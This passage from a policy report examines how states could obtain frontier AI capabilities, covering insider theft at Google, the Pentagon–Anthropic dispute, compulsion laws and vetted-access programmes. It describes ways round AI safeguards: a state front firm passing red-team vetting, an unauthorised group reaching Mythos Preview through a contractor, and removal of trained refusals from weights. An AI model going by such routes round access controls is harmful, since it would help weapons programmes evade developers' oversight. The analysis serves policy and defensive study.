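Part 810 would have to change a lot to fit AI. Enriched uranium is a specific material, and few people know how to produce it. Training methods spread through published papers, open software and thousands of engineers who change jobs often, and the same method can improve a weapons simulation or a customer-service chatbot. Exempting published research would leave much of the field unregulated, but without that exemption the rule would restrict university lectures. A workable version would probably cover only a small group, such as people who know the unpublished methods behind the strongest models, and only their paid work for certain governments and the companies they control. Regulators would have to revise the list of covered methods every few months,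 because developers and academics keep publishing them.

### What an employer can do

Each of the main security measures works against some kinds of recruitment and not others.

| | Compartments | Logging | Vetting | Limits on later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful hiring | Reduce how much one person knows | No help: memory leaves no record | Little help: the person has done nothing wrong | The only measure aimed at it |
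| Copying files | Reduce what one person can take | Strong, if someone examines the records | May find a secret second job | No help |
| Questions to internal models | Limit who can use unrestricted versions | Strong, because the company holds the questions | May find pressure or payments | No help |
| Planted workers | Keep new and remote staff away from secrets | May find remote-control software | Strong, with identity checks in person | No help |

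Narrower compartments might have kept Ding from some of the TPU designs he took, with little disruption to Google's work. His own work focused on software for GPUs, but he also copied detailed designs for TPUs. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work involved them. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Both statements may be true of different documents. AI researchers are harder to separate in this way, because people improving a model often need to know what other teams have tried.

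Google had the logs it needed but did not connect them in time. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents between May 2022 and May 2023, an average of fewer than four a day. A limit on upload volume would have caught this rate only if Google had set it low enough to interrupt ordinary work. A rule against uploading company documents to personal accounts would apply at any volume, but Ding converted his notes into PDFs, which made them harder for software to recognise. When Google found the December upload, it asked Ding about it and accepted his explanation. If it had searched his full history that day, it would have found the earlier files three weeks sooner.

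A company can log questions to an internal model more easily than copied files because the model runs on its own computers. It can require a named user for each session, keep the questions, and have a second person approve the use of an unrestricted version. The reviewer may still struggle to distinguish a recruited biologist from a safety tester, because testers also have to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover insiders whom a state has compromised, so it does not require defences built for this case.

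Checks when hiring would have done little to stop Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before he copied anything. Repeated checks might have worked, because by then he was presenting himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company. Google learned of this from a conference, so occasionally searching company registers and investor events could be more useful than a long questionnaire. To stop planted workers, an employer can meet new staff in person, compare their faces with their documents, and give them their laptops directly. These checks cost little, but they don't help if a government approaches a genuine employee later.

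A company also can't easily learn that a government has threatened an employee's parents. Its investigators have no access to intelligence files, and an employee who fears losing a job or visa has reason to keep quiet. The company could offer confidential help to staff who report being approached by a government, including legal advice and a promise not to dismiss them for reporting it. That may reveal more than asking all staff about relatives abroad, but it works only if staff trust the company.

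### Foreign-born researchers and the China Initiative

An AI developer that stopped hiring Chinese citizens would exclude many of the researchers in its field. MacroPolo, a research group in Chicago, found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the US. US employment law also generally forbids companies from rejecting applicants because of their national origin.

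Exclusion can also supply the foreign programme with staff. In the early 1950s the US government detained Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, over suspected communist ties. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the country's missile programme. Suppose, for illustration, that five of a developer's 1,000 Chinese-born researchers would pass on secrets. Dismissing all 1,000 would stop those five, but 995 other skilled people would also lose their jobs, and Chinese employers could lawfully hire any who went home. The exclusion would help the developer only if the five could do more damage than a large group of lawful recruits.

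The US Department of Justice investigated scientists on a large scale under its China Initiative, which it set up in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, trade secret theft and hacking. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding their links to Chinese institutions, even where nobody had accused them of stealing anything. A judge acquitted one of them, the University of Tennessee engineering professor Anming Hu, of every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft.

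The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no bias in its decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. That perception matters for security as well as fairness, because staff who think any link to China will make them suspects are less likely to report an approach from a Chinese official.

Prosecutors charged Ding two years after the initiative ended, but the same concern arose in his case. In April 2025 Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 also reported that he later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The theft convictions rest on Google's files and Ding's own actions, so Chhabria's doubts do not undermine them.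 The espionage law also remains usable, as the Department of Justice has since won a conviction under it against a fibre-laser expert who stole defence research from his employer.

### California's ban on non-compete terms

Employers in California have little control over where their engineers go next. State law voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor, and since 2024 this has applied regardless of where the employee signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in the state. Free movement between companies is widely credited with helping Silicon Valley grow, and it lets researchers who think their employer is reckless leave for a rival.

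Companies can still forbid staff to take documents, use trade secrets or run a competing business while employed. Ding's contract with Google contained all three rules, and he broke them. Such terms give a company grounds to dismiss or sue someone it catches breaking them, but they don't stop an engineer from resigning without keeping any company files and taking a job in Shanghai.

Congress could restrict such jobs directly, because a federal law would override California's. A 2022 law already requires US intelligence officers in certain posts to wait at least 30 months after leaving before they work for most foreign governments. They accept this as a condition of secret government work, but most AI engineers have never held a security clearance. A similar law for AI staff would need to define which jobs count as sensitive, and foreign researchers might decline those jobs if they could not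 later go home to work.

Delaying a departing employee's move to a new employer can be useful even when banning it is impossible. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain, where non-compete terms can be lawful, on paid leave for up to a year. If Epoch AI is right that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, year-old methods need nearly three times as much as the newest ones to perform equally well. But Google wrote those terms to slow commercial rivals, and a British court could do little about an engineer who had already started work at a weapons laboratory abroad.

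## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and laws that compel AI companies

A developer's own government can get access to a model by signing a contract, without a front company or a recruit inside the firm. If the developer objects to the terms, the government can threaten to use the law. The US government signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and made such a threat in February 2026, when they could not agree on new terms. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, not about making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the court papers give unusual detail about what a government gets when it buys a model and what it might try to force a company to supply.

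### What the government already had

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the arrangement.

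Once a Claude Gov model was running, Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor scored the prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Only the contract limited what the department could do with Claude.

In these respects the Pentagon was nearly as free as someone who had stolen the weights. It was still subject to any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, and it needed the company for each new version. But Anthropic could relax refusals for a government it trusted. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission.

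The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, was one of Anthropic's customers. It responded to the dispute by pausing work it funded that used Anthropic's models and sending the company stop-work orders. These steps don't show that Claude helped anyone design a warhead, because the agency also works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put its models in the National Laboratories, and listed modelling and simulation among national security agencies' uses of Claude.

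### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Neither of these concerned weapons design. If the court's summary of the talks is complete, a US nuclear laboratory could have used Claude for weapons research under the terms Anthropic was offering.

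In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threats on the day of the meeting, citing unnamed sources. Anthropic's head of policy gave a matching account, which the government did not later dispute.

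Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. At the same time, he said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover.

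The talks still continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government never issued an order under the Defense Production Act.

### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, within laws that Congress makes and courts enforce. A company that can forbid lawful uses has a say in military decisions, although no voter chose it. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing an attack could not sensibly wait for the company's answer.

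Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, a military that depends on a supplier has reason to worry when the supplier questions how its product is used.

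Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. It had trained and tested Claude, and did not think the model was reliable enough to fight without human control. On surveillance, it argued that AI can harm Americans' privacy in ways existing law does not address. This is a strong answer to "all lawful uses", because a promise to obey the law offers little protection against harms the law does not cover. The department's own lawyers would also usually be the first to decide what was lawful.

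Anthropic's other strong argument was that the Pentagon could buy from other companies. Amodei called the choice of contractor the department's "prerogative", and Fortune (2026) noted that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, defence and technology leaders called it a "category error" to use a measure designed for foreign infiltration against a US company for keeping such safeguards.

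The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should command military operations, and Anthropic has the stronger one about whether a supplier may decline a contract. For a weapons programme, the availability of other suppliers matters more than which side is right. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was already deploying other leading models adapted for military use. If a government has several developers on its soil, one developer's refusal can delay it but can't prevent it from getting a capable model.

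### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public.

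On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case concerning a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas read that law as covering "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", so the department would have to keep trusting the company.

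The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that Amodei had published a long essay on limits for AI weapons in January without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only when he rejected the contract term. His refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also forbade contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, a ban that would not have made any military system safer. Lin struck down that wider ban, and the D.C. Circuit's case concerned only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

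Under Katsas's reading, a developer could lose its defence business for training a model to refuse something the Pentagon may lawfully do, however openly it explains the refusal. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, while Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

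The label can make refusing to supply a model very expensive, though it doesn't compel anyone to supply one. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

For now, the designation in Lin's case is void, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to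 agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, explains how the Act might apply to AI. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in the article he finds serious arguments on both sides. When it was published, Congress had extended the Act to September 2026, so any order after that depends on renewal.

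The Act's main section gives the government two powers. The first lets it make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for defence. The government used the allocation power to ration metals such as copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but has seldom used it since.

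| Order to the developer | The government's argument | The developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Serve us before other customers | This is the Act's everyday use | Weak, if it already sells the product |
| Supply the model without the contract's limits | The weights are the same, so only the terms of sale change | The limits are part of the service, and nobody can buy it without them |
| Retrain the model to remove its refusals | The Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly cover those |

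Hegseth most likely had the second order in mind. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording about conditions slightly favours the government there, though he agrees with another lawyer that neither side is certain to win. A Commerce Department regulation lets companies reject orders for items they don't supply, or from buyers who won't accept their regular terms, unless the department directs otherwise in either case.

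Forced retraining would be harder to justify. US courts are sceptical when an agency claims a vast new power from a vaguely worded law. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government would have a better case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly lets it compel companies. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression, and that the constitution forbids the government to make a company express values it rejects, though no court has settled that question.

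The two limits in the Pentagon dispute were purely contractual, so deleting them would not have changed Claude itself. But refusals to help with dangerous biology are partly trained into the weights, and a new contract would leave them in place.

A government might avoid the argument about retraining by ordering the developer to hand over the weights. Government engineers could then remove the refusals themselves. Whether weights count as "materials" under the Act is untested, and the developer would surely object that it does not sell them. But if such an order succeeded, the state would get everything it could get by stealing the weights, along with the developer's documentation.

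A company that receives an order can go to court, but refusing to comply in the meantime is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency halt to the order. He also points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat made companies agree to his terms. The threat failed with Anthropic, but other developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work too.

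### China's National Intelligence Law

In 2017 China passed a National Intelligence Law that Western governments often cite as proof that no Chinese company can refuse the country's security services. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of companies. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

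Lawyers have argued about these articles mostly in connection with Huawei, the telecoms company. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, acting for Huawei, gave US regulators an opinion that Chinese law did not let the government order manufacturers to plant back doors in their equipment. The opinion relied on the wording that limits the duty to lawful intelligence work. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the opinion treated those limits as if they restrained the Communist Party and the security services in practice. A company would have no independent court to enforce them.

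Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks foreign readers make too much of Article 7, which states a general duty and doesn't define intelligence work. But he also thinks the exact wording matters little, because the Chinese state has other ways to get what it wants from a company. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law could reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups, which would include the Singapore subsidiaries that buy US models.

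Clarke and Daum can both be right because they address slightly different questions. The law's text is vaguer than many Western officials suggest, but a Chinese company would still find it very hard to refuse a firm request. Anthropic defied the Pentagon in public, sued twice and won once. No Chinese AI company has done anything similar. The US government also has secret powers, such as making communications companies hand over foreigners' messages under the supervision of a special court. But a US company can usually challenge an order before a judge who does not answer to the agency that issued it.

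China's intelligence law covers help for intelligence agencies, which might want a developer's customer records or private use of an unreleased model. A missile laboratory that wanted a developer's help would more naturally sign a contract than rely on this law. A separate 2010 law would let the state requisition civilian resources if China declared a national defence mobilisation. No order to an AI company under the intelligence law seems to have become public, but Article 7 also requires secrecy, so we can't conclude much from the lack of public orders.

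### What Chinese AI companies do for the military

China also has a policy of civil-military integration, which US officials usually call military-civil fusion. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the commission that oversees it since 2017. It aims to let the armed forces draw on civilian research and companies, and vice versa. The government mostly encourages companies to volunteer, using money, shared standards and easier access to defence contracts. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai of CNAS argued in 2021 that US officials exaggerate how well the policy works, and that the armed forces had often struggled to bring in private companies.

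Later evidence suggests that the military has become better at it. CSET studied more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their institutes were the leading suppliers, but many of the winners were private companies without a long history of defence work. When this many companies are willing to sell to a government, it will rarely need to use legal compulsion.

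The record on the best-known developers is more disputed:

- **DeepSeek.** A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. DeepSeek did not respond. Because it publishes its weights, many of those records may describe other companies' systems that run its models without its help.
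- **Alibaba.** In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo which claimed that Alibaba gave the military technical support for operations against US targets. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it nonsense.
- **Z.AI.** The US Commerce Department put the company, then known in English as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.
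- **Baidu.** After a 2024 report that military researchers had tested their own AI system with its Ernie chatbot, Baidu said it had no connection with them, and that they would have used the version open to the public.

Baidu's answer is plausible. A company can truthfully deny working with military researchers even while they use its model, if they can sign up like anyone else or if the company publishes the model's weights. These cases are good evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese models, but much weaker evidence that the developers work for the military, and they don't show that the government forced anyone to help.

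### Other nuclear-armed states

Several other governments with nuclear weapons have AI companies within reach and some power to requisition what they make or do.

| State | Companies within reach | Power | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | A 2023 law lets the cabinet requisition people, goods and services when a threat affects the nation's essential activities or defence | Needs a formal decree; the state must pay |
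| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's London laboratory | Emergency regulations can requisition property; national security notices can make telecoms operators provide services | The regulations lapse after 30 days; an AI developer may not count as a telecoms operator; DeepMind's parent is American |
| Russia | Sber and Yandex | A 2022 law forbids companies to refuse certain defence contracts for military operations abroad | Few in practice, but Russian models trail the leaders |

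None of these governments appears to have used such a power to obtain an AI model. France has had no need to, because Mistral supplies its armed forces under a framework agreement. India and Israel have smaller developers and their own emergency powers, while North Korea's government controls its industry directly.

The UK is unusual because leading AI researchers work there for a company that is also subject to US law and can keep its weights outside Britain. A British order might therefore bind the staff without giving the government access to the model.

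### Should a weapons threshold bind the developer's own government?

A company could fully meet SL4, or any other security standard written against "state attackers", and still give its own government everything a foreign attacker wants, because a contract or a lawful order isn't an attack. Anthropic's 2025 state-programme threshold did not name or exempt any country. But the phrase "moderately resourced state programs" describes Pakistan or North Korea much better than the United States, which has one of the best-funded weapons programmes.

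One view is that this is right, because governments lawfully hold weapons and, in a democracy, answer for them to voters, legislators and courts. A company that refused to help its own country's nuclear deterrent would be making defence policy without a mandate. It might also leave that country weaker than rivals whose developers cannot refuse. Amodei accepts much of this. He wants AI to help democracies defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and in a March statement Anthropic wrote that operational decisions belong to the military.

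The opposing view is that a threshold measures how dangerous a model is, and a dangerous model is still dangerous when the customer is the developer's own government. If a laboratory in New Mexico designs a warhead faster, a rival may still respond by building more of its own. Governments also change, and the next administration will inherit any model or method that this one obtains. On this view, a developer should ask the same question about every state's programme, starting with the state most likely to request its help.

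The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China and Russia. A rule that let developers help lawful arsenals would therefore cover DeepSeek's help to Chinese warhead designers as well as Anthropic's to American ones, which the rule's American supporters may not want. Anyone who wants to treat the two differently has to argue from democracy or alliances, and then explain what should happen when a democratic government makes a demand that its own courts find unlawful, as Lin did in August.

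The disagreement mostly disappears for chemical and biological weapons. Almost every state has renounced them by treaty, and US law makes developing a biological weapon a crime, so no government could demand help with one as a "lawful use". Anthropic's current thresholds now cover only these weapons. Anthropic could apply those thresholds to every state, including the United States, without asking the US government to give up anything it may legally do. Biodefence would raise the difficult cases, because government scientists have legitimate reasons to ask questions that the filters block, and outsiders can't easily check how they use the answers.

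The real conflict between the two views is over nuclear weapons, and a developer's safety policy is a poor way to resolve it. A company can't stop a government that has the law on its side, and it is hard to see why the company's managers should decide how large a deterrent the country needs. But the company can publish which governments use its models with fewer safeguards, whether its limits on weapons work apply to those governments, and whether it would challenge an order to remove the limits. Secrecy rules might prevent it from disclosing a particular order, so it would have to state its policy before receiving one.

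### When a company copies and its government collects

The Chinese companies accused of copying US models through fake accounts seem to have wanted better products. Their government could benefit even if it never asked for the copying.

Suppose a Chinese company spends the spring collecting Claude's answers on programming and long technical tasks. It trains a new model on them and sells the model to banks and factories. In the autumn, a military intelligence agency asks the company for a private copy and engineers to install it on a closed network. If Anthropic then closed the company's Claude accounts, that would not affect the copy.

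Compulsion alone gives a government only what its domestic companies have already built, but distillation lets those companies copy skills from foreign models. A company may have no interest in weapons, but the government can still compel it to hand over the copied skills. The state can therefore draw on a foreign model without running an account or deciding in advance that it wants the model's skills. The foreign developer has reason to treat the copying as a commercial dispute. The US agencies' finding that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns matters less than it seems, because the government could demand the skills long after the copying ended.

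The agency would still get only the partial copy that the company had made. Compelling the company helps the agency little when the company publishes its weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done. It helps most when the company keeps its best model private, as Alibaba has done with some Qwen models, or when the agency needs the company's engineers to adapt a model to secret work.

No public case shows every step of this chain, but Moonshot's comes closest. US agencies accuse the company of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude, and Anthropic found a customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who was using Moonshot's service for surveillance. But that customer appears to have signed up voluntarily, and Moonshot was passing the requests to Claude instead of answering them with its own model.

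## Vetted access to Claude Mythos and the checking of customers

A developer can choose its customers, even though it can't stop a foreign government from giving them orders. Anthropic now offers its least restricted models only to customers it has approved, an arrangement called vetted access, and OpenAI runs similar programmes. Most customers of both companies go through much lighter checks.

### One model under two names

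Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and customers have to apply for access.

The two differ in the classifiers that check requests. Anthropic described how these work when it launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and Anthropic tells the user. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approval removes the classifiers only for the customer's own field, so a company that tests computer networks still gets the same biology classifiers as the public.

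A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking abilities, and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable quickly by making the classifiers deliberately broad, so they sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

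Fable performs almost as well as Mythos outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one set of scientific research tasks. The classifiers probably blocked little in those tasks, and the gap would be much larger on questions about pathogens. But if a weapons programme mainly needs simulation software and routine engineering, an ordinary Fable account is nearly as useful to it as approval for Mythos.

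### Who can get Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to an early version of Claude Mythos to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June, about 200 had access, including new organisations from 15 countries in industries such as power and healthcare, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

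In October Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security work, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the rules:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
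- Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Up to 75 people can use it. The organisation must prove that it does this work and confirm that it runs background checks.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks. Up to 25 people can use it, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government.

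Biomedical researchers apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

A patient state could meet the conditions for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without professional accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. A state could set up such a firm and have it do honest work for real clients. This would cost far more than opening an ordinary account, but an intelligence service could easily afford it. Anthropic could still refuse access.

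Approved customers may not pass their access on. A security company can use Mythos for a client only with separate permission, and the client may see the finished report but may not prompt the model. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, listed reasons for turning applicants down, including the risks that someone might divert the model's abilities and that access "could be compelled". Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These criteria address legal compulsion more directly than its Responsible Scaling Policy does, but they are factors in a private decision, and Anthropic did not explain how it weighs them.

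The first known failure came within weeks of the April release, when an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview, the early version, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Careful vetting of the 40 approved organisations could not have prevented this, because the group did not get in through any of them.

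### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI at first opened its security tools to far more people than Anthropic did. In April 2026 Axios contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's list of 40. The two companies' rules have since become more alike. Both now let individuals apply for the lowest tier of cyber access and accept only organisations for the higher tiers.

OpenAI began checking organisations in April 2025. At that time, one government identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also ask some applicants for a tax or registration number, business documents, and proof that they can act for the company. An organisation that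 fails can keep the access it already has.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has a lower tier, Blue, that reduces refusals on some models. The Red tier reduces refusals on more models and adds models built for cybersecurity. Customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and they can reach it through the API only from internet addresses registered in advance. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell access or relay other people's requests.

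Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key to sign in, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. The key makes it harder to steal a login or sell it to strangers, but its holder can still type in someone else's questions. OpenAI also says on the page that a technical fault in its verification process led it to withdraw access from some individuals and ask them to reapply.

For biology, OpenAI gives the customer's institution more of the responsibility. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person to oversee use of the model. Institutions must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI handles access to GPT-Rosalind, its strongest biology model, separately. A further programme is open only to select institutions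 with service agreements, and *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers.

| Programme | Who can apply | Evidence | What approval brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of the work | Fewer blocks on defensive security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of past testing work, background checks on staff | Fewer blocks on authorised attacks |
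| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity or organisation check, security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its security work | Fewer refusals on more models, and special cyber models |
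| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Affiliation, research purpose, controls on insiders | Main models for approved biology work |

### How to screen a customer

Banks have screened customers for decades under the name "know your customer", and most proposals for screening AI customers borrow the banks' steps. Suppose a small company in Dubai that sells industrial valves applies for access to an AI developer's API.

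The developer first has to establish that the company exists and that the applicant is a real person who works for it. For most customers, a registration number and a passport are enough. They are weaker evidence when a state is behind the application, because it can issue a genuine passport in a false name or pay a foreigner to apply.

The next check is on the customer's beneficial owner. Under a US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018, banks had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a company, plus one person who controlled it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention beneficial owners in their published lists of what applicants must supply, although both companies may check more than they list. The valve company's registered owner might be a local businessman whose money comes from a foreign missile laboratory. Official records may not help much even in rich countries. In March 2025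 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a law that would have made them report their owners to the government.

The developer also asks customers what they want the model for and checks whether the answer fits their business. A valve company would look odd asking for help with virology, but a request for software to simulate fluid flow would look normal, even though a missile programme needs such software too.

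Continued monitoring then checks whether the customer is doing what it said it would do. It should also catch changes of owner, because an honest company can be sold a year after it signs up. The 30-day limit on Anthropic's records protects customers' privacy, but it means that an investigator looking into a three-year project may find records of only the last month, unless an earlier alarm led Anthropic to keep more.

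The last step is reporting. A US bank that suspects a crime must file a report with the Treasury, may not warn the customer, and has legal protection when it files. AI developers appear to have no comparable general duty. Anthropic chose to tell two senators about the campaign it attributed to Alibaba.

### The plan to screen cloud customers

The first proposals for bank-style customer checks in AI were for companies that rent out computers. In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They had noticed a gap in US export controls, which could stop a Chinese company from buying advanced chips but not from renting the same chips through the cloud.

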